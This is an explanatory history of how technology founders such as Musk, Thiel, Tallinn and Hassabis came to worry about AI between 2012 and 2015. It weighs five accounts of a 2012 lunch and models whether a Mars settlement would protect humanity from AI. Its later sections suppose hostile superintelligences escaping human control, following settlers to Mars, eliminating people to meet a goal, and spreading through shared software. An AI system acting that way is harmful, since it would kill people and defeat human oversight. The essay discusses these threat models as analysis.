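# Technology founders' early interest in AI safety, 2012 to 2015, and the argument that AI matters more than spaceflight

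## What did technology founders believe about AI and space before 2012?

Between about 2012 and 2015, a handful of technology founders and investors came to think that artificial intelligence might matter more for humanity's future than almost anything else they could work on, including settling Mars. The best known are Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla; Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and then became an investor; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of the internet-calling service Skype; Larry Page, the co-founder of Google; and Sam Altman, who then ran a startup incubator. They disagreed with one another, sometimes bitterly, and their money and disagreements helped shape DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014; the grants made by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit; and OpenAI, which Musk, Altman and others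 founded in late 2015.

Most accounts of how technology founders became interested in AI safety come from the participants, often many years later and often during a dispute. Statements from before 2012 are therefore useful, particularly Musk's, because he spoke on the record about his long-term missions when he had no AI company to defend.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence means a system far better than the best humans in practically every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term prospects. In a 2015 conversation on the website Edge, Tallinn split these risks into natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which humanity has always faced, and technological ones, which grow as technology gets more powerful. AI safety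 is research and governance meant to keep powerful AI from causing serious harm.

### The intelligence explosion

The classic argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who developed it over several years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM lecture, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962) described how this could happen. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times more would produce one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and spending a little more would produce one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine,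 teach it how it works, and ask it for a better design.

The version that people quote is from 1965, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
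5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people ever need to make.

Good made the last step conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and objected that Good had ignored the worst consequences. That seems a little unfair, since Good had mentioned extermination in 1959.

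The argument is elegant, but step 4 needs an extra assumption about how hard each improvement is to find, so the argument isn't the "simple and elegant proof" that James Barrat calls it in a book excerpt on Gizmodo. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after fifty generations the machines are more than a hundred times as capable as the first. If the gains instead halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above where it began. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the five steps don't rule out the second case.

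Two other parts of Good's view get less attention. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which is close to the opposite of what most people who now cite him want. Good also predicted, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that someone would more probably than not build the machine within the twentieth century. The failure of that prediction doesn't affect his argument, since none of its steps depends on timing, but anyone who encountered the idea in 2005 or 2010 encountered the failed prediction with it.

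### What Musk said Mars was for

Musk's interest in Mars is older than SpaceX. In August 2001 he spoke at the annual convention of the Mars Society, which campaigns for human missions to the planet. According to SpaceRef's *Millionaires and billionaires*, he told the audience that making humans a "multiplanet species" was among the most important things anyone could do, and that people would still remember it in a million years. He had no rocket company in mind yet, but was setting up a Life to Mars Foundation, which would start by sending mice into space and might later land something on Mars, a mission he named Mars Oasis. He discussed the plan on a radio programme that October, according to the listing for The Space Show's *Broadcast 2346 (Special Edition)*.

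How a charity project became a company is clearest in a talk Musk gave at Stanford in October 2003, which survives as Stanford eCorner's *Opportunities in Space* (2003). He had wondered why spaceflight had gone sideways since the Apollo moon landings while nearly every other technology improved. His first guess was that the public had lost interest, and that money would follow excitement. So he planned to land a small robotic greenhouse on Mars, with seeds in dehydrated gel, for $15 million to $20 million. The cheapest American launcher, Boeing's Delta 2, cost about $50 million. Musk went to Moscow three times to buy a refurbished ballistic missile, reached a deal, and backed away because he disliked the risk. Then he gathered experienced rocket engineers over a series of Saturdays in early 2002 to find out whether an American company could build a cheap and reliable launcher. They finished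 at about the time PayPal, in which he was a major figure, agreed to sell itself to eBay, and he moved to Los Angeles to start SpaceX. (Musk's dates slip a little here. He put the start of his space research in early 2002, months after his speech to the Mars Society.)

By 2008 Musk no longer thought a lack of public will was holding back space exploration. In The Henry Ford's *Transcript of a Video Oral History Interview with Elon Musk* (2009), recorded in June 2008, he said there was plenty of public will, especially in the United States, and that the problem was the price of getting to space. He wanted to cut that price by at least a factor of ten. He later said in CBS News' *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk on putting boots on the moon and Mars* that he had given SpaceX a 90% chance of failing.

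SpaceX's founding purpose was cheaper launch, and Mars was the reason Musk cared about cheaper launch. At a conference in May 2003, the host asked why Mars had inspired him to start the company. Musk replied that SpaceX was a commercial company with a launch problem to solve, and that Mars was "a personal ambition", according to the transcript published as Strategic News Service's *On to Mars* (2020).

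In 2007, a PBS interviewer asked Musk whether people had ruined Earth so badly that a new civilization elsewhere was the only hope. "No, not at all," Musk said, according to the transcript at The Singju Post. He was optimistic about Earth, and favored a spacefaring future because it would be more exciting and would make human experience richer and more diverse. His answer did not include the argument known from his later speeches, that a self-sufficient settlement on Mars would let humanity survive a catastrophe on Earth. A year later, in the interview for the Henry Ford museum, he said that perhaps ten events stand out in the history of life, including the first single cells, the move from ocean to land, and consciousness, and that life reaching a second planet belongs on that list. He thought this justified spending a small share of humanity's resources, but said that other problems mattered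 too.

None of this material mentions AI. In both interviews Musk named the internet, sustainable energy and space as the fields that, as a student, he had expected to affect humanity's future most. He was recalling the mid-1990s, so his answers are better evidence of what he thought in 2007 and 2008, the period in question here, than of what he thought at college. If AI had been on his mind, he could easily have mentioned it. In a later interview, Musk Words' *How to Build the Future*, he was asked a similar question about what a 22-year-old should work on, and said AI was probably the biggest single influence on humanity in the near term.

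### The people who worried about AI

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his unease to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998.

The people who made AI risk their main occupation were much less established. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist with no academic post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with money from two private donors. ("Singularity" was Vinge's word for the moment when superhuman intelligence arrives.) The Institute initially aimed to build such an intelligence. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes its mission as making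 safe advanced AI because of the enormous good it could do. Yudkowsky grew more worried about the dangers, and by 2005, when the Institute moved to Silicon Valley, its main work was finding and managing them.

In a statement of its views, the Singularity Institute warned that an AI indifferent to people might want the scarce resources they need to stay alive for something else. It dismissed the idea that machines would come to resent their low status, as in films about robot uprisings. The Institute also admitted that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would happen, and suspected that the obstacle was a lack of insight about software, which faster chips would not supply.

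From 2006 the Institute ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of AI, at first with Stanford University. Thiel helped pay for the conference and also supported the Institute. His foundation had given the Institute $1.6 million by 2018, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, but that figure doesn't show how much he had given by 2012. In 2011 the Institute's offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. At the end of 2012 it sold its name and the summits, and it has since been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

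This circle was small, but it had connections to technology founders. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind in 2010, and Thiel became their first major investor. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays.

Tallinn had helped write the software behind Skype and sold his shares when eBay bought the company in 2005. Accounts differ on when he discovered Yudkowsky's work. According to Popular Science, he came across Yudkowsky's online essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007. He then wrote a program to collect more than a thousand of Yudkowsky's writings, put them in order and format them for his phone, and spent most of a year reading them. Tallinn told Edge that he came to Yudkowsky during a 2009 lawsuit between Skype's founders and its new owners, which kept him from his daily work and left him looking for something important to do. Tallinn gave his account first and tied it to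 a datable event, so 2009 is the safer date for his serious involvement, though he may well have read the first essay earlier. Both accounts put his first meeting with Yudkowsky in or around 2009.

The meeting took place at a Panera Bread café in Millbrae, near San Francisco, after Tallinn wrote to say that preparing for AI to surpass human intelligence was "one of the top tasks for humanity". They talked for four hours. Afterwards Tallinn gave the Institute $5,000, the first of his many gifts to AI safety.

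Good's argument, as retold by Yudkowsky, convinced Tallinn. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, he said he had read it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and that he approached arguments as a programmer approaches code, looking for the bug. When he couldn't find one, he gave the idea some probability. This is a sensible way to treat a strange claim, but a reader can miss a bug, and the assumption in step 4 is easy to miss. His second reason was his own ability to help. He told Edge that inequality and global warming were important, but that he could not make a significant difference there. Hardly any prominent people would talk about existential risk, so a founder of Skype could help just by lending his name.

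### AI in 2012

The field that worried Yudkowsky and Tallinn had a long record of disappointment. Researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956 with high hopes, but by the 1970s their early predictions had failed and an "AI winter", a slump in confidence, had set in. By the late 2000s the field was improving, but only in narrow systems, which could beat people at one task and do nothing else. Examples include chess programs and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

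In *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* history of the founders' rivalries, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) recall that the AI achievement that caught the public's attention in 2012 was a system that identified cats on YouTube with 16% accuracy. The test behind that figure had about 20,000 object categories, so the task was harder than it sounds, but the system still did not look much like a threat to civilization.

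That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever published a much stronger result. They had trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units, to recognize objects in photographs. In the field's main contest, each program got five guesses at the label for each picture. All five of their network's guesses were wrong for about 15% of the pictures, compared with about 26% for the next-best entry.

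This first changed how much companies would pay for AI researchers. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to join it. Hinton, who told the *Times* reporters that "we did not know how much we were worth", held an auction instead. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and, briefly, DeepMind took part, and Hinton and his students stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to work for Google. The result was weaker as evidence about AGI, because the network only labelled pictures and so was as narrow as Watson. But it showed that neural networks could suddenly outperform rival methods by a wide margin, and Good had guessed in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

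Before that autumn, a founder who wanted a mission for the next century had good reasons to pick space. Apollo had shown that people could leave Earth, the physics was settled, and engineers could work on reducing the cost of rockets. There were also paying customers. NASA had awarded SpaceX a $278 million contract by the time of the PBS interview. Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Richard Branson of Virgin and Paul Allen of Microsoft had all put money into spaceflight. Famous founders spent much more on space than on AGI, which suggests that most founders ranked space higher, though nobody polled founders on the question.

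AGI offered nothing comparable to work on, and people who took it seriously risked ridicule. The science journalist John Horgan, who had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he was "perpetually astonished" by smart people who believe preposterous things, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Tallinn for the 2018 fireside chat, recalled that around 2010 the subject was "just too weird" for a respectable, tenured computer scientist to worry about in public. A founder who looked for expert opinion on AGI in those years would have found a few enthusiasts, many more professors who avoided the question, and a 1965 forecast whose deadline had passed.

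## What did Hassabis and Musk say to each other in 2012?

In 2012 Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's three founders, had lunch with Musk at SpaceX's rocket factory outside Los Angeles. Musk explained why he wanted to go to Mars, and Hassabis brought up superintelligent AI. In the usual version of the story, Hassabis said the AI could follow people to Mars, and Musk fell silent. Musk invested in DeepMind soon after the lunch.

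The 2012 conversation is the earliest reported occasion on which Musk weighed AI against Mars. He didn't mention AI in his interviews of 2007 and 2008, but by mid-2014 he was warning about it on television. The published accounts of the conversation only start in 2017, and they disagree about whether Hassabis alerted Musk to the danger of AI or Musk already had it in mind.

### How Hassabis got to Musk

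Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved chess. One of his co-founders knew Yudkowsky and got the DeepMind group speaking slots at the 2010 Singularity Summit, which guaranteed them an invitation to Thiel's party. There, Hassabis talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight, which have the same value in chess but very different strengths, and didn't pitch his company. Thiel invited the group back the next day to hear the pitch, and he and his firm invested about $2.25 million.

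By 2012 Hassabis needed more money for DeepMind, which had no product and a very expensive goal. The company had given up nearly half its shares for Thiel's money, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay based on a biography and a documentary about Hassabis, and Thiel now hesitated to invest more. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the biography, says Thiel stopped investing in late 2012, when he found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. No source gives the month of the lunch, so Hassabis may not yet have known that Thiel would stop.

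Thiel's fund had also invested in SpaceX, and Hassabis met Musk at a conference that the fund organised. In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Isaacson (2023) quotes Hassabis as saying that the two "hit it off right away" and that he then visited the SpaceX factory. Metz and colleagues make the same events sound more like a sales call, writing that Hassabis "worked his way into Mr. Musk's orbit" and "secured a tour". After the tour, the two men ate in the canteen above the assembly lines.

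### The five tellings

In a 2017 profile of Musk for *Vanity Fair*, Maureen Dowd writes that he called settling other planets the most important project in the world, and Hassabis replied that his own project, superintelligence, was. Musk answered that AI was one reason to settle Mars, since people would need a "bolt-hole" if it turned on them. Hassabis, amused, said the AI would just follow them. Dowd adds that Musk thinks there are scenarios in which it wouldn't.

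In Isaacson's account, Musk says that rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilization. Hassabis tells him to add AI to the list of threats, because machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Neither man boasts in this version or says that AI would follow people to Mars.

Metz and colleagues published their account three months after Isaacson's. In it, Musk wants to go to Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis says the plan will work as long as superintelligent machines don't follow and destroy humanity there too, a danger Musk hadn't thought about.

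Thiel told the story in June 2025, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. In this version, Hassabis speaks first, telling Musk that he is building a superhuman AI and that it is the most important project in the world. Musk replies that his own project, turning humans into an interplanetary species, is the most important, and Hassabis says that his AI will be able to follow Musk to Mars.

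Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, gave the most dramatic version at his book launch, in a conversation the Council on Foreign Relations transcribed as *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. In his telling, Musk boasts first, then says that if anything goes wrong with Earth, people can just go to Mars. Hassabis replies that an AI that wanted to follow Musk would build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk says, "I think I want to do AI, too," and tries to buy DeepMind.

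| Teller | What Mars was for | Rival claims to the most important project? | Who said AI would follow? | Did Musk call Mars a refuge from AI? | Musk's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowd, 2017 | Settling other planets, partly as a refuge from AI | Yes, Musk first | Hassabis | Yes | Stayed anxious |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | Surviving war, an asteroid or collapse | No | Nobody | No | Silent for almost a minute |
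| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Escaping overpopulation and other dangers | No | Hassabis | No | Speechless |
| Thiel, June 2025 | Making humans interplanetary | Yes, Hassabis first | Hassabis | No | Went quiet |
| Mallaby at the Council on Foreign Relations, 2026 | Somewhere to go if anything went wrong on Earth | Yes, Musk first | Hassabis | Not by name | Long silence, then wanted to do AI himself |

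### Had Musk already thought about AI?

Dowd's and Isaacson's accounts can't both be right. In Dowd's, Musk already fears AI and has made it part of his case for Mars, and Hassabis finds this funny. In Isaacson's, Musk's list of dangers doesn't include AI until Hassabis adds it. The account by Metz and colleagues is consistent with either, because the "particular danger" Musk hadn't considered could be AI in general or only the prospect of AI reaching Mars.

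Musk's earlier interviews slightly favour Isaacson's account. Musk had talked about his long-term missions for years without mentioning AI, so it is plausible that he hadn't yet added it to his list in 2012. But the last of those interviews was four years before the lunch, and Musk had known Thiel, who was funding the Singularity Summit, since their PayPal days. He could easily have become worried about AI in between.

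There is also some reason to think the "bolt-hole" idea dates from 2017. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* (2017), which summarised Dowd's profile when it came out, gives escape from rogue AI as one of Musk's current reasons for leaving Earth. People who retell an old conversation often supply their present reasons for what they did. Dowd may have recorded Musk's 2017 view of what Mars was for and placed it in the 2012 canteen conversation.

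The overpopulation motive in Metz and colleagues looks doubtful for a different reason. The world was adding roughly 80 million people a year, and no fleet of rockets could carry more than a small fraction of them. Musk had spent a decade working on the price of launches and would have known this. By 2023 he was complaining to Isaacson that people were having too few children. War, asteroids and collapse make much more sense as reasons for a settlement, because even a small one would be enough for humanity to survive them.

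### How many witnesses are there?

Hassabis and Musk are the only known witnesses, so the five accounts rest on two sources at most, and perhaps mostly on one. Isaacson quotes Hassabis directly about the visit. According to the publisher of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Mallaby had more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, so his version probably comes largely from Hassabis as well. Mallaby also interviewed critics and rivals, such as DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, but no account places any of them at the lunch. Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 people and name no source for this scene, though they quote Hassabis a few paragraphs earlier on how he won over Thiel.

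Musk's side is harder to trace. Isaacson, who had long access to him, writes that Musk "decided that Hassabis might be right", which only Musk could know. Dowd doesn't attribute the scene to anyone, but her aside that Musk sees scenarios in which AI wouldn't follow humans to Mars suggests that she asked him about the story and he didn't deny it. This is weak confirmation, but the best available from his side.

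Thiel's version is hearsay, and he more or less presents it that way. He called it the "rough conversation" and spoke of "my telling of the history". He may have heard about the lunch from Hassabis or Musk soon afterwards, which would make his account useful. But the story had been public for eight years by 2025, so he may have absorbed the versions already in print, and then his account would add no evidence. Mallaby may also have relied on those versions, since he wrote after everyone else.

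### What Musk was saying by 2014

The earliest dated record of the idea is an interview Musk gave to CNBC in June 2014. He said he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, and that the outcome could be dangerous. He had just said that the first people might reach Mars in 10 or 12 years, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*, and the interviewer suggested escaping there if there was no other option. "The A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly," Musk said, in the transcript quoted in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion from the time. He didn't say where he had got the idea, and when the interviewer asked what anyone could do about the dangers, he said he didn't know.

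Musk repeated the point that October at a *Vanity Fair* conference, where Isaacson interviewed him on stage. Musk said Mars would be a poor escape route because the catastrophe would probably follow people into space (Geier, 2014, *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*). Isaacson had therefore heard the idea from Musk in person nine years before he published the only account of the lunch that omits it.

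These remarks show that Musk held the view within about two years of the lunch. They also count against Thiel's claim to Douthat that Musk took until 2024 to process what Hassabis had said. But Musk may not have got the idea from Hassabis, since anyone who believes in superintelligence and cheap rockets can work out that the superintelligence could use the rockets, and Musk was well placed to do so.

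Musk's 2014 remarks don't refute Dowd either. If he called Mars a bolt-hole in 2012 and Hassabis corrected him, we would expect him to dismiss the idea two years later. But he later came back to it. By Isaacson's account, in the spring of 2023 Musk was wondering whether there was time to build a colony on Mars before AI destroyed civilization on Earth. His view of Mars as a refuge has changed enough that no later statement can settle what he said over lunch.

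### What each man gains from the story

Hassabis comes out very well in nearly every version, winning an argument with the most famous technologist of the day, in Musk's own factory, with one sentence. The sentence also served his interests at the time. In warning that his technology could pursue humanity to another planet, he was claiming to a possible investor that it would be very powerful. Huxiu attributes Musk's investment partly to another pitch, in which Hassabis presented DeepMind as a new Manhattan Project and himself as its Oppenheimer.

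Hassabis's approach to Thiel makes the line about Mars more believable. He had opened with chess because Thiel loved it, and opening with Mars for Musk, who loved Mars, would be the same technique. Mallaby recalls that colleagues at Hassabis's earlier games company called him "the Jedi" for his salesmanship. But someone who prepares good lines is also likely to improve them when retelling the story.

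The story also makes Musk look good, because his silence shows him taking a warning seriously and it gives his investment a public-spirited motive. Dowd's version suits him best, since in it he has already seen the danger and Hassabis laughs it off. By 2017 he had reason to prefer that version. He had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and lost out to Google, and according to *Book review* he later denounced Hassabis as an evil genius, partly because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. In late 2018 emails to his OpenAI colleagues, reproduced in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, he wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis" and called this unfortunate.

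Still, Musk probably didn't make up the central exchange, because Hassabis gets the better of him in it. Even in Dowd's version, which is the most favourable to Musk, Hassabis has the last word. If Musk was her source, he credited the best line to a man he had come to see as a dangerous rival, which people don't usually do with lines they thought of themselves.

### The firm core and the embellishment

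Hassabis and Musk met in 2012 through Thiel's fund. Hassabis toured SpaceX, and they talked in the canteen about Mars and about AI that could surpass people. Musk invested in DeepMind soon afterwards. No account contradicts any of this, and Musk's remarks to CNBC independently support the claim that he invested.

Hassabis probably also said that AI could follow people to Mars. Four of the five people who tell the story attribute the remark to him, and Musk was making the same point in public by June 2014. The main evidence against it is that Isaacson leaves it out, which matters because he is the one who quotes Hassabis on the visit. But his account of the whole conversation is only a few sentences long, and he could have cut the remark for length.

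The story that Hassabis and Musk each claimed to be working on the world's most important project is plausible but not established, and accounts differ on who made the claim first. Musk had told the Mars Society in 2001 that making humans multiplanetary was among the most important things anyone could do, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis told sceptical investors that AI was the biggest invention in human history. Both claims are in character, so they are easy to believe, but people retelling the conversation could just as easily have reconstructed them afterwards.

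Four versions of the story mention Musk's silence, but it doesn't mean that Hassabis had made him doubt his plans for Mars, because Musk goes quiet when he thinks. Isaacson describes another of Musk's "long silences" in 2023, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, calls the habit "batch processing". The reported length of the silence at lunch, "almost a minute", is an estimate.

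Only Mallaby's talk includes the AI that builds its own rocket and Musk's announcement that he wants to do AI too. Mallaby was speaking to a laughing audience, and he went straight from the lunch to Musk's attempt to buy DeepMind, which came more than a year later.

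## Would a settlement on Mars protect humanity from AI?

The remark that AI could follow people to Mars is an objection to one argument for going there, the backup argument, which holds that a self-sufficient settlement on another planet would let humanity survive a catastrophe on Earth. The objection mostly succeeds. A settlement would probably give little protection against a hostile superintelligence, and it might take a century before it protected against anything. But it would eventually help with other disasters, including some that AI might cause.

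### The backup argument

Musk made the argument in 2014, when Ross Andersen interviewed him for the magazine *Aeon* and asked why anyone should spend money on space while Earth has so much misery. Musk replied, in a passage reprinted in Gizmodo's *We Have a “Duty” to Explore Space, Says Elon Musk*, that poverty and disease would be irrelevant if a catastrophe made humanity extinct. He also saw a warning in the absence of visible alien life, which he said could mean there are "a whole lot of dead, one-planet civilisations" (extract in The Frailest Thing's *Elon Musk Prophet of Cosmic Manifest Destiny*, 2014).

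That October, at MIT, he described settling other planets as life insurance for life as a whole, according to CBC Network's *Mission to Mars and Existential Threats* (2014). He said the technology to do it had become available for the first time in Earth's history, and that people should use the chance while they had it.

The best-known version came a year later from the blogger Tim Urban, who had interviewed Musk. Urban compared Earth to a hard drive on which every species is a document. Marginal Revolution's *Why Elon Musk Wants to Go to Mars* (2015) excerpts the analogy, in which the drive has crashed five times in a year. Most crashes erased about 70% of the documents, and one erased 95%. The human document is two hours old. Anyone who owned such a drive would copy the human document onto a second drive.

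Written out, the argument needs three premises:

1. Catastrophes strike planets independently, so that Mars is unlikely to suffer one just when Earth does.
2. The settlement can live without Earth.
3. The danger can't travel from one planet to the other.

If all three are true, humanity can survive the loss of Earth. It is safe to assume that an asteroid impact or supervolcano on Earth would spare Mars, though a nearby supernova could harm both planets. In his reply, Hassabis disputes the claim that the danger can't travel. In Urban's terms, a second drive protects well against mechanical failure but poorly against a virus that copies itself onto every drive it can reach.

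By 2014 Musk had accepted that AI was an exception, yet he kept arguing that a Mars settlement would serve as a backup for humanity. The two views are consistent, because a settlement that doesn't protect people from AI could still be worth building as protection against other dangers. Its value as a backup depends on how much of the total danger comes from AI.

The hard-drive analogy obscures the answer because it compresses hundreds of millions of years into one. The last crash, five weeks ago, represents the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, so a month on the drive represents more than 50 million years. A crash every couple of months therefore corresponds to a mass extinction roughly every hundred million years. The chance of one in any given century is about one in a million, which is too low to be a reason to hurry to settle Mars.

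In Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates the natural risk of human extinction from how long mammal species last. The average is about a million years, so he puts the risk at not much more than one in a million per year, or one in 10,000 per century. He thinks the risk from human activity is far higher. So a backup settlement is urgent almost entirely because of dangers that people create, which are also the dangers most likely to go with the settlers or reach them later.

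### How much would a second planet help?

A small model with purely illustrative numbers makes the trade-off clearer. Let L be the chance per century of a disaster that wipes out everyone on one planet but doesn't spread to the other. Let A be the chance per century of a disaster that reaches both planets. The second kind of disaster is a common-cause risk, which means it can strike every settlement at once, so having several gives little protection.

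With one planet, humanity survives the century only if neither disaster happens, so the risk of extinction is 1 − (1 − L)(1 − A). With two planets, humanity dies out if the shared disaster happens or if both planets suffer local disasters, so the risk is A + (1 − A)L².

| Local risk (L) | Shared risk (A) | Extinction risk, one planet | Extinction risk, two planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 14.5% | 10.2% |
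| 5% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.35% |

The settlement removes more than nine tenths of the danger when the shared risk is tiny, but less than a third when the shared risk is 10%. In the second case, even a hundred more settlements could not bring the total risk below 10%.

The settlement reduces the risk by similar amounts in both rows, 4.7 percentage points in one and 4.3 in the other. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is very dangerous, and that it would reach Mars, therefore has little reason to think the settlement is worth less than before. But its value relative to the alternatives changes. Halving the shared risk from 10% to 5%, with everyone still on Earth, would bring the total risk to just under 10%, which is slightly lower than the settlement would bring it.

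The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord draws the same distinction in *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that spreading across planets protects against risks that are statistically independent between planets, but that war, disease or tyranny on one planet makes the same thing somewhat more likely on another. A disaster with unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, would probably reach all of them. Ord therefore considers space settlement helpful but far from sufficient. He roughly estimates the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes combined. If these estimates are anywhere near right, the first row of the table is the relevant one, and Mars would be useful mainly against engineered disease.

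The model assumes that a Martian city is no more fragile than Earth, which is unrealistic for the first few generations. If the settlement had a 50% chance of failing during the century, the two-planet risk in the first row would be about 12%, and the benefit would roughly halve. However, the model also understates the benefit by leaving out rescue. If survivors on one planet could resettle the other within a few decades, local disasters would cause extinction only if they struck both planets in quick succession. The model also assumes that the settlement already exists and that building it changes neither L nor A.

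### Would the AI follow?

The reply works only if the AI survives the disaster it causes, can reach Mars, and has a reason to go there. Many possible AI disasters don't meet all three conditions.

Some disasters involving AI might kill almost everyone on Earth without reaching Mars. For example, someone might use AI to design a pandemic. Mars is months away by ship, so an infected crew would probably fall ill before landing, and the settlers could refuse to let them in. AI systems might also help to start a nuclear war that destroys the power stations and chip factories they depend on. In the model, disasters like these belong in L. If three of the ten percentage points of shared risk moved from A to L, the risk with two planets would fall from 10.2% to about 7.6%.

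Distance might help too. Sandberg points out that a spacecraft is a natural quarantine, that communication delays limit the spread of dangerous information, and that an attacker would need interplanetary weapons. He concedes that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone, but thinks dispersion would give people time to respond. This seems right for a half-competent system, which the settlers might study and learn to stop. Against a superintelligence that controlled all of Earth's industry, it's hard to see how the time would help settlers living in pressurised buildings at a known location. A commenter on Practical Ethics argues that anyone able to kill the people in Earth's bunkers and submarines could easily send a few warheads to Mars.

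An AI might have no reason to follow people to Mars, depending on its goals. Geier reported that Musk, on stage with Isaacson in 2014, gave the example of a self-improving spam filter that decides the best way to get rid of spam is to get rid of people. This filter would have a reason to follow people to Mars, since they would presumably send email there. An AI that only wanted Earth's land and electricity might ignore a distant town. But a town that could survive without Earth would also be able to make computers and might one day build a rival AI, so even an AI with no interest in people would have some reason to deal with them.

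Physics would not be much of an obstacle to a hostile AI reaching Mars. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could colonise other galaxies. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when they have had so much time to spread, and were not writing about hostile AI. Their plan relies on replicators, machines that build copies of themselves from local materials, and they assume that one could weigh 30 grams, including its AI.

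To power the launches, machines would dismantle Mercury. They would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use a tenth of the available energy to throw material into space. They would turn that material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back to Mercury, speeding up the digging. Even if each batch took five years to process and put in place, Mercury would be gone in about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The finished collectors could gather enough energy in six hours to send probes to more than 700 million galaxies.

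Mars is very close by comparison. The machines might not even need to travel there, because the swarm would orbit between Mars and the Sun. If it captured most of the sunlight, the settlers' crops and solar panels would fail.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that any task people can do can be automated, and they expect the necessary AI and replicators at some point in "the next few millennia". Their paper is good evidence that a mature machine civilisation could take Mars at will. It is much weaker evidence about the first AI to escape human control, which might have only existing rockets and factories to use for years. If AIs routinely killed their makers and then expanded into space, we might expect to see signs of it, and we don't. This is only slightly reassuring, because we would also see no signs if intelligent life were extremely rare.

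Settlers would probably bring AI to Mars with them. Musk told Andersen that even a million settlers would each have to be incredibly productive, because they would have to recreate Earth's industrial base. Machines would have to do most of that work. A Martian city would therefore depend on automation more than any city on Earth, and would probably run much of the same software, with updates arriving by radio within minutes. The settlers could cut the radio link, but that would help only if they noticed the problem before it reached them. This is a difficulty for the backup argument, because a settlement has less protection from AI the more it relies on AI to live without Earth.

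### Could the settlers live without Earth?

Even if the AI never left Earth, the settlement would have to survive without supplies from Earth. Musk's own figures show how hard this would be. *Elon Musk's mission to Mars* (Lowy Institute, 2014) quotes him as saying that a self-sustaining colony would need a million people. In a passage quoted by Longreads, he says they would have to mine and refine every material themselves, with no trees, no oil and no ready supply of oxygen. Moving a million people at 100 per ship would take 10,000 trips, and each of those would need about ten more for cargo, for a total of around 100,000 trips by what Musk called "a giant spaceship".

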